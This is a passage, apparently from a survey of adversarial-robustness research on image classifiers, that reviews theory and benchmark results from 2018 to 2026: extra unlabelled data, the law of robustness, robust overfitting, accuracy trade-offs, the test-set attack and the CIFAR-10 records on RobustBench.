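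The proof of the second result considers a learner who makes the best possible use of the examples. When $n$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ has only small entries, because the examples provide too little evidence for larger ones. If every entry is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from new examples of class $+1$ and add it to those of class $-1$. Given what the learner knows, both classes are then centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than chance. The attacker uses the same shift on every example and against every classifier, so the model also reproduces the transfer of attacks between networks.

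The square root of the dimension is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. These figures show how a dataset could be ample for ordinary accuracy and far too small for robust accuracy, but they are not estimates for real photographs, because the theorem does not specify the constants.

Schmidt and colleagues suggested only that a shortage of data explains the difficulty "at least partially", and that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. Real images might be less noisy than their model, and a method with built-in knowledge of images might need fewer of them. The paper also gives an example in which robustness requires no extra data. If every entry is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. Adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training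 images it needed on MNIST, which resembles this case, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" (2018) also reported experiments with networks trained on subsets of real datasets. The clearest result came from SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

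### Unlabelled and borrowed images

Collecting millions of labelled photographs is expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra images need no labels. Robustness requires a network to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, and it can be trained to do this without the correct label. A network with ordinary training also labels CIFAR-10 images well enough to supply the missing labels. Carmon and colleagues proved that in the two-Gaussian model, all the extra examples can be unlabelled.

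"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (2019) added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came, to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its method trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the new ones, and then trains a second network on everything with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 62.5%, against 55.4% for TRADES alone, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

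On SVHN, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 images without their labels to 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, had the same idea at the same time. They trained a network on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and another 32,000 without labels. It reached 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 55.5% when all the images had labels and 32.5% with only the 4,000 labelled images. This is strong evidence that unlabelled images can replace labelled ones, but it does not show how much either kind adds beyond the full dataset.

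Their results on that question were weaker. They added up to 500,000 of the tiny images to CIFAR-10 and tested with a stronger attack than most researchers used. TRADES scored 52.58% under this attack. Their networks of the same depth, 34 layers, scored 52.64% with 100,000 added images, 53.35% with 200,000 and 48.99% with 500,000. They attributed the drop at 500,000 to irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues may have avoided it by training their selection program to recognise images that belonged to none of the ten classes. With 200,000 added images, the gain was 5 points under a weaker 20-step attack but less than 1 point under the stronger one.

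Uesato and colleagues then noticed that the network performed poorly even on its training images, so they made it deeper. With 106 layers and 200,000 extra images, it scored 56.30%. About four fifths of their gain over TRADES came only after they tripled the depth.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, ran adversarial training on labelled ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then continued training on CIFAR-10 for only five passes through the data. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. When they left out the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, a smaller network lost only about one point, so the gain did not come only from seeing more images of similar objects.

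The gains remained in later testing, though most scores fell a little. The last two columns give RobustBench's AutoAttack scores for the same CIFAR-10 networks and their baselines.

| Work | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Reported robust accuracy, baseline to new | AutoAttack, baseline | AutoAttack, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | about 1.28 million, labelled, other subjects | 45.8% to 57.4% | 44.0% | 54.9% |
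| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000, unlabelled | 55.4% to 62.5% | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 200,000, unlabelled, with a deeper network | 52.6% to 56.3% | 53.1% | 56.0% |

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (June 2019) has the most confident title of this group. It concludes that robust learning "can be almost as easy as standard generalization" on the two-Gaussian problem, but it leaves "more challenging real tasks" to future work.

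### Very deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille trained ImageNet classifiers of 152 to 638 layers on adversarial images only, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They tested the networks with a 2,000-step attack that had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label. Robust accuracy rose with depth, from 42.2% at 152 layers to 43.8% at 200, 44.6% at 338, 46.2% at 518 and 46.7% at 638. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points to the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network, but only 0.5 points to the clean accuracy of an ordinary one.

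Xie and Yuille concluded that deep networks "are still shallow" for adversarial learning, and encouraged others to build larger ones. They did not forecast how much robustness larger networks would gain. Their results suggest slow progress, since quadrupling the depth added 4.5 points of accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 62.1% to 67.2%, so the gap between the two stayed at about 20 points.

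### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) offered a reason why robust networks might have to be very large. They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which a model can magnify a change to its input. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier bounded this constant for AlexNet.

Take $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, and a model with $p$ parameters. Suppose that the labels contain some unpredictable noise, and that the model fits them more closely than anyone could without memorising part of that noise. Then, leaving aside constants, logarithms and a factor for how closely the model fits,

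$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. In high dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average value almost everywhere. It therefore cannot often output both $+1$ and $-1$, and the rarer of the two has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. If both labels are common among the $n$ examples, the chance that the function matches every label is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. For one of these functions to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

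In classical theory, a model needs only about as many parameters as examples to fit the data. With $p=n$, however, $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping $L$ constant takes about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many. Because that number grows with $n$, a larger dataset also needs a larger model. This fits the finding by Uesato and colleagues that a 34-layer network was too small for the extra images.

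Bubeck and Sellke then applied the law to real images, in a passage they called "highly speculative". They replaced $d$ with a smaller "effective dimension", because such images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. For MNIST this gave between $10^6$ and $10^7$ parameters. In Mądry's experiments, robust accuracy had jumped at about $2 \times 10^5$ parameters and continued to rise up to about $3 \times 10^6$. The estimate matches these results only roughly, but it is much closer than the classical rule's estimate of about $10^4$.

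For ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, they assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000 and estimated that a robust model would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. They therefore raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet only because the networks were too small.

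This is the most specific statement in the case for scale because it gives a dataset and a model size. But the size depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would require only about $6 \times 10^8$ parameters, a size networks had already reached. They gave a reason why that estimate might be too low for their purpose, but they had no measurement of the correct value.

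The law also sets only a minimum size, so a network with $10^{11}$ parameters could still fail to be robust without contradicting it. Bubeck and Sellke also noted that their theorem concerns the fit to training data and L2 distance, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under L-infinity distance. Later work has done more to extend the theorem than to test the ImageNet estimate. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped some of the theorem's assumptions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, models with several outputs.

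The researchers who proposed the law noted that it applies only to models that fit the noise in their training data, so stopping training early can avoid it. Researchers had already found that stopping early helps robustness.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly, so engineers train for as long as their budget allows. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can instead make a network less robust on new images. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, after 100 passes through the data. The error under attack on test images soon fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the error on the training images kept falling. They named this robust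 overfitting.

"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" (2020) reported robust overfitting, in which test error under attack rises late in training, on every dataset it tested. On SVHN this error rose from a low of 39.0% to 45.6% at the end of training, and on CIFAR-100 from 71.9% to 78.6%. The largest rise was on ImageNet, from 62.7% to 85.5% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Gentler learning rate schedules smoothed the error curve but did not prevent the overfitting, and the lowest error they reached was higher.

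The remedy was to save the version of the network that performed best during training. With this change alone, Mądry's method reached an error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, level with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. TRADES had also relied on early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the progress that newer training methods had made since 2017. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which lowers the measured error slightly, but this bias is far too small to explain the improvement.

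Results from early stopping weakened part of the case for scale. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured their gain of 11.6 points against a network that had trained for too long. Under AutoAttack, their pre-trained network scores 54.9%, while the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues scores 53.4% without any extra images. The comparison is not exact because the early-stopped network is twice as wide, but much of the apparent benefit of pre-training probably came from stopping in time. The gain that Carmon and colleagues reported holds up better, since their network scores 59.5%, about 6 points above the early-stopped network.

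Rice and colleagues found that changing the network's size didn't prevent the overfitting either. They also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none of these worked better on its own than early stopping. Only unlabelled data did, producing a better network at some points in training, though its results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

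On a fixed set of images, more computation eventually makes a network less robust. This fits the view of Schmidt and colleagues that the main shortage was of data. It also means that developers could not improve robustness just by training for longer, as they could with ordinary accuracy. In the same month, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) questioned the value of data too, and argued that extra examples can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

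### The forecast in the numbers

None of these researchers gave a date or a target for robust accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it "conceivable" that pre-training could remove the need for more data on the task itself. Carmon and colleagues asked whether enough unlabelled data might be "a universal cure" for the shortage of examples, and left the question open. They came closest to a prediction in their last sentence, where they expected unlabelled data "to provide continued benefit", a very safe claim that proved correct.

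Readers could have made a more precise forecast from Carmon and colleagues' data. Adding 100,000 images to the original 50,000 tripled the training set and raised robust accuracy by about 3.5 points. Adding 500,000 made the training set eleven times as large and raised robust accuracy by about 7 points. Both results work out to about 2 points for each doubling of the data. At that rate, going from 62.5% to 90% would take about 13 more doublings, or about 5 billion suitable images.

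Two data points are a weak basis for this extrapolation, and Carmon and colleagues warned that tuning problems made the trend hard to judge. Still, the extrapolation would have predicted later results well. Networks trained on 300 million generated images were only a few percentage points below the line, although they were also much larger.

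## 2018 to 2021: doubts that the problem could be solved, or was the right one

Researchers who called for more data or larger networks assumed that a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and that the remaining problem was to train one. From January 2018 several groups questioned this. Some tried to prove that every classifier has adversarial examples, or that robustness always reduces accuracy. Others thought that making classifiers robust to norm-bounded perturbations would do little to stop a real attacker.

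### Why a short step reaches so far

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, widely known as "Adversarial Spheres". A classifier had to tell which of two hollow spheres a point lay on. The spheres had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for mistakes by moving points along their own sphere, so that the right answer never changed. The nearest mistake to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, whereas the nearest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no mistakes.

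The explanation is a property of high-dimensional spheres called concentration of measure. On a globe, about 90% of the northern hemisphere lies more than a tenth of the globe's radius from the equator. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, almost none of it does. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. The proof takes five steps:

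1. Suppose that every image is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and that the classifier labels at most half of the sphere "cat". The other labels together cover at least half.
2. Call a cat picture safe if the classifier labels it correctly and gives the same label to every point within a distance $\epsilon$. A safe picture must lie outside the region of the other labels, and more than $\epsilon$ from it.
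3. Now enlarge that region by $\epsilon$ in every direction. By a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, no region that covers half the sphere grows less than a hemisphere does.
4. A hemisphere enlarged by $\epsilon$ leaves at most a fraction $\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere uncovered, so the safe region is no larger than that.
5. Let $V$ be the highest density of cat pictures anywhere, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. The share of cat pictures that are safe is then at most

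$$V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

If cat pictures are spread evenly over half of the sphere, $V$ is 2, and with 3,072 dimensions and a step of 0.1, fewer than one cat picture in three million is safe. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so no training method or amount of data can avoid this limit.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a related result for their own task. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same bell-curve conversion as in randomised smoothing. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits this average distance to about 0.10, and doubling the limit requires an error rate below two in a million. The three networks they trained, one of them with 29 million parameters, all came close to the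 limit, so on this task a network could become more robust only by making far fewer ordinary mistakes.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems apply to every classifier, but only when the data is widely spread. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, the bound no longer rules anything out once $V$ exceeds about 7 million, meaning that the cat pictures are crowded into a seven-millionth of the sphere. Photographs are surely more crowded than that, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that such concentrated data could escape the theorems' limits.

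They also proved a version for images whose pixel values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It limits robustness substantially under L2 distance but very little under the L-infinity measure that most defences use. If images were spread evenly over the space, with a tenth in each of ten classes, the theorem would guarantee errors on only about 13% of them at the usual budget of 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 networks still fail on about twice as many. Shafahi and colleagues could construct cases that nearly match the theorem, so a better proof would not strengthen the result much.

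They then tested the common belief that more pixels make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the width of the image. This means a larger digit is no easier to attack relative to its size. But when they compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the complexity of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. They suspected, though, that the limit for complex images was worse than people imagine.

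Gilmer and colleagues looked for a similar limit on MNIST and found that an ordinary network was far from reaching it. They constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59. The mistakes of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% were only 1.3 away. A network could therefore become about five times as robust without making fewer ordinary errors. Even the sphere task can be solved. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) built a classifier for it that makes almost no errors, under attack or not, from a modest number of examples. The classifier works because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always about 1.41 times the radius apart, so the distances between points show which sphere they are on.

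Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made the more realistic assumption that photographs come from a generator, a function that turns a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve into an image. If the generator is smooth, a small change to the list makes only a small change to the image. When the list is long, a small change to most lists is also enough to give the image a different label. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, they calculated that a change of 10% of an image's length (its L2 distance from a black image) is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. The adversarially trained network they tested failed on a quarter of images with changes of 0.2%, so by this estimate classifiers could become 50 times as robust before they reached the limit.

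A theorem about every classifier also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that if human vision resists small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) also applied geometric bounds to human vision. Most later accounts are more cautious. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if the images of each class are concentrated enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere theorems as a warning about geometry that does not settle anything about real photographs.

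### A price in clean accuracy

A weaker claim is that robustness is possible but reduces accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a toy task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and a list of numbers. The first number equals $y$ in 95% of examples and $-y$ in the rest. The other $d$ numbers come from a bell curve centred at $\eta y$ with a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

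If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, each of these weak numbers is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can move the centre of the weak numbers from 0.03 to −0.03, where it lies for the other class, and the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, because such small changes don't affect its answer.

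No classifier can have both advantages. Take one that is 99% accurate on 1,000 ordinary examples. The first number is wrong in about 50 of them, and the classifier can afford at most 10 errors, so it can follow the first number in at most 10 of those 50 cases, or 20%. Under attack, the 950 examples with a correct first number look exactly like ordinary examples of the other class with a wrong one. The classifier follows the first number in at most 20% of these too, which gives at most 190 right answers. The remaining 50 examples add nothing, because the classifier has already used up its errors. In general, with $p$ for the reliability of the first number, a clean error rate of $\delta$ limits robust accuracy to

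$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 95%, the upper limit on robust accuracy is 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More data does not raise this limit, whereas Schmidt and colleagues' two-Gaussian problem became solvable with enough examples.

Experiments on real images gave some support for a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank with more images, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites a comparison by Su and others of 18 ImageNet architectures, in which the more accurate networks were also more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues accepted the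 trade-off and designed their TRADES method around it. A method based on TRADES won a 2018 contest against about 2,000 submissions.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 42.3 points under attack, so it makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than about 16% of its images. In the 2018 keynote, Goodfellow calculated a threshold of 7.1% for logit pairing on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues later broke that defence, so the true threshold was higher.

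The toy task was built so that no classifier could be both accurate and robust, so it cannot show that the same is true of photographs. Human vision seems to be a counterexample, though Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile clues that people ignore. Members of the same group later described very similar tasks in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier does exist, and adversarial training finds it but ordinary training does not.

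Yang and colleagues gave the most direct reply in 2020, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If images of different classes are always more than twice the budget apart, their norm balls never overlap, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known image can be right throughout every ball. Goodfellow's figures for MNIST had already suggested that classes were this far apart, since even the closest pair of different digits, 1s aside, was more than twice the usual budget apart. Yang and colleagues measured the distances in several standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and found the classes far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods.

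This shows that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't a property of the images at the usual perturbation budgets, but not that anyone can find the ideal classifier. The separation holds between images whose labels are known, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest such image is poor at recognising new photographs. Robust models now lose less accuracy than they used to, but even those of 2026 usually lose some.

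### Patterns that are real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explained why ordinary training might produce vulnerable networks even when more robust ones exist. They suggested that photographs contain many faint patterns that people don't notice, and that these patterns predict the label but can be erased or reversed by a small change. Training only for accuracy does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

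They tested this with a relabelling experiment. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, picked a random class, say cat, and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network labelled the picture "cat". They stored the altered picture with that label and did the same for the whole training set, so a person looking through it would have seen dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

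On CIFAR-10, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original images and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images in a class received the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7%, even though the visible content of the training images consistently matched the wrong label. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one. The new network could have learned to recognise real cats only from the adversarial changes, so those changes must contain patterns that real cats share.

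The same idea explains transfer. Networks trained separately on the same kind of data pick up the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that the ones that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with examples made against the original network.

This gave reason to doubt that the weakness would disappear as classifiers improved, because a more accurate network may be using more of the fragile patterns. It gave less reason to expect a permanent gap, since adversarial training discourages a network from using those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that other causes might exist. Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that contained no useful pattern, and a network trained on them learned nothing about real images.

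In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common the two kinds are. When they repeated the relabelling experiment, the accuracies were 62.0% and 33.4%. With adversarial examples built not to transfer, the accuracies were 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. These examples depend on quirks of one network, which classified about 86% of them correctly again after small random crops, rotations and colour changes. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of the successful attacks mostly exploited such quirks at a budget of 3/255. At 8/255, the budget researchers usually test, only 0.2% did, so Ilyas and colleagues seem to have been largely right at that budget.

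Crawford and colleagues found less support for a second result from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had also altered the training images to contain mainly the patterns an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust classifier. That raised the hope that a cleaned dataset could replace adversarial training. In the 2026 replication, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. The network had learned to use fragile patterns that the cleaned images still contained.

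### Objections to the norm ball

While theorists argued about whether classifiers could be made robust to norm-bounded perturbations, others questioned whether that was the right goal. In the keynote slides *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) objected that every model with a border between classes has adversarial examples under the usual definition. Evans also argued that the definition limits the attacker unnaturally and treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable. An attacker who can choose the starting image has a much easier task. In one of Evans's experiments, a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 needed 82 steps for the average image but only 3.6 for the 20 easiest.

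Evans preferred a definition based on what the input does. Under this definition, a malicious PDF file is adversarial if the detector passes it and it still does its damage, however different it looks from the original. Evans's group wrote a program that randomly inserted, deleted and replaced parts of malicious PDFs, and ran the modified files on a virtual machine to see which ones still worked. A single insertion got 162 of 500 files past detection. But only three papers at the workshop used a definition of this kind, while six used one based on small distances.

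The usual definition of robustness also relies on one measure of distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that making a classifier more robust under one norm can make it less robust under another. They also showed that adversarial training inside balls around the data can use examples inefficiently, because the balls cover so little of the space near the data.

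Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticized the norm ball in *Motivating the Rules of the Game* and concluded that researchers should reduce the error rate on ordinary images, or the total volume of inputs that cause errors. An attacker who can send any picture benefits from either kind of mistake.

In September 2018 Brown and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Carlini, proposed a contest without norm balls in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit a classifier that told birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when unsure. Attackers could submit any picture, as long as people agreed on what it showed, and they won if the classifier confidently gave the wrong label. To win the large prize, a defender had to make no such mistake while still answering on most ordinary photographs. In 2019 Goodfellow still referred to the contest's "eventual winner", and none seems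 to have emerged since. The norm-ball setting remained the standard one.

### The test set attack

Goodfellow (2019) took the criticism further in *A Research Agenda*. Robust accuracy allows for the worst change to each image, but the images are a random sample. A real attacker can often choose the image too, and use it more than once.

The test set attack, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game* had described, needs no gradient and no altered images. The attacker sends ordinary test images to the classifier until it gets one wrong, and then sends that image again and again. If the classifier has an error rate $r$, finding the first mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average. Over $m$ tries, the share of errors is about

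$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

An excellent CIFAR-10 classifier has an error rate of 2%, so an attacker needs about 50 tries to find an image it misclassifies. If the attacker can send 10,000 images and repeats that one for the rest, the classifier will be wrong about 99.5% of the time.

Adversarial training doesn't help against an attacker who tries unaltered images until one is misclassified, because it rarely lowers the error rate on such images and often raises it. Mądry's wide network gets about 13% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, so this attacker would need about eight tries on average. A certified defence doesn't help either, because it guarantees only that small changes to an image won't change the classifier's answer, which may already be wrong.

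Goodfellow then considered the obvious remedies. One was to reduce the classifier's ordinary error rate, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had recommended in the paper he co-wrote with them. To keep the attacker's success to 5% over 10,000 tries, the classifier would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. In many tasks, the proportion of ambiguous examples is probably higher than that, so no fixed classifier could reach that rate. A patient attacker could also send more than 10,000 images.

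Randomizing the classifier's answers doesn't solve the problem either. If the classifier is more likely to give a wrong label than the right one for even one image, it mislabels that image at least half the time, and the attacker can keep sending it. A classifier that declines to answer when unsure makes fewer mistakes, but the attacker needs only one. Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model, even one with randomized answers, is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point.

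The alternative was a dynamic model, which keeps changing while in use. Goodfellow's deliberately simple example was a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to label the same one twice. The attacker can no longer repeat a mistake, so the error rate under the attack falls back to the ordinary 2% or lower. Goodfellow did not think this was practical. An attacker could get around it by adding a little noise to each copy, and a spam filter that refuses repeats would reject a legitimate message sent to two people. An attacker with a copy of the model could also find thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each one once.

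How much the argument matters depends on what happens to an attacker after a failed try. Goodfellow compared a face recognition system at a guarded entrance with a program that detects faked images. Someone who keeps trying strange glasses at the entrance will probably be arrested before finding a pair that works. Someone who wants to spread a fake can upload many versions from anonymous accounts, wait for one to pass, and distribute it with the detector's approval. The attack is also weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. With ten classes, the 50 tries become roughly 500, and for a speech recogniser, which can return any sentence, the number is impractically large.

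Within those limits the arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it applies to any system that strangers can query easily and whose mistakes can be reused. It is less clear that the model itself has to change. Someone running a fixed classifier can limit the number of queries per user, block an input after the first complaint, or send doubtful cases to a person. Goodfellow listed similar measures to use alongside a dynamic model, and suspected that a defence would show almost no benefit until all the necessary parts were in place. He had hoped for "something simple" a few years earlier, but was now asking other researchers to help find a solution.

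## 2020 to 2026: robust accuracy on standard benchmarks, and forecasts of it

While Goodfellow was asking for models that keep changing, most researchers kept working on defenses against norm-bounded perturbations. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 network had 44% accuracy under attack at the usual budget of 8/255. By 2024 the best had almost 74%. In 2021 professional forecasters began to predict this number for fixed dates, which allows a rare comparison of the field's expectations with results.

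### Two scores for every network

RobustBench gives each network two scores, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated with a valid attack of any kind. It ranks networks by the second score. Its maintainers offer to add any better attack, or any test adapted to a particular defence.

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 list had 98 robust networks. The two scores were identical for 82 of them and differed by at most 0.13 points for 11 more. The other five had an unusual component. A network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer dropped 11.1 points under a stronger attack, one with a block that solves a differential equation dropped 7.1, and a mixture of two networks dropped 0.4. The last two use MeanSparse, which flattens small fluctuations in a trained network's internal signals. They dropped 3.1 and 2.2 points under an attack that uses the gradient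 substitution Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018.

AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for plain adversarial training and less reliable for defenses that add something to it. The close agreement on the other 93 networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because few of them have been tested with an attack designed for them.

### The CIFAR-10 record

Five papers have raised the record for robust accuracy since 2019. The first four are *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and *Robust Principles* (2023). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds the current record. The table gives the best-known scores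 on the leaderboard.

| Year | Record set by | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Images added to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | 87.14% | none |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 53.08% | 84.92% | none |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 89.69% | 500,000 unlabelled |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | 65.87% | 91.10% | real images |
| 2021 | *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 66.56% | 92.23% | real images |
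| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million generated |
| 2023 | *Robust Principles* | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million generated |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million generated |

The record for robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points between mid-2017 and mid-2024, or about 4.2 points a year. It rose about 6.5 points a year until October 2020 and about 2.1 points a year after that. Over the seven years, the share of images that an attacker can turn into errors fell from 56% to 26%. Clean accuracy also rose, and the gap between it and robust accuracy shrank from 43 points to 20.

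Nobody has added a higher score to RobustBench since 2024. Bunzel remarked in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from that year. The leaderboard covers only submitted models, so the gap could mean that researchers have run out of ideas or that they have lost interest in competing. If the pace of 2020 to 2024 had continued, the record would have reached about 78% by mid-2026.

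### What raised the score

Several leaderboard entries use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which is 70 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the basic design. Comparing them separates the effect of the training images from that of network size.

| Images added to the original 50,000 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
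| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
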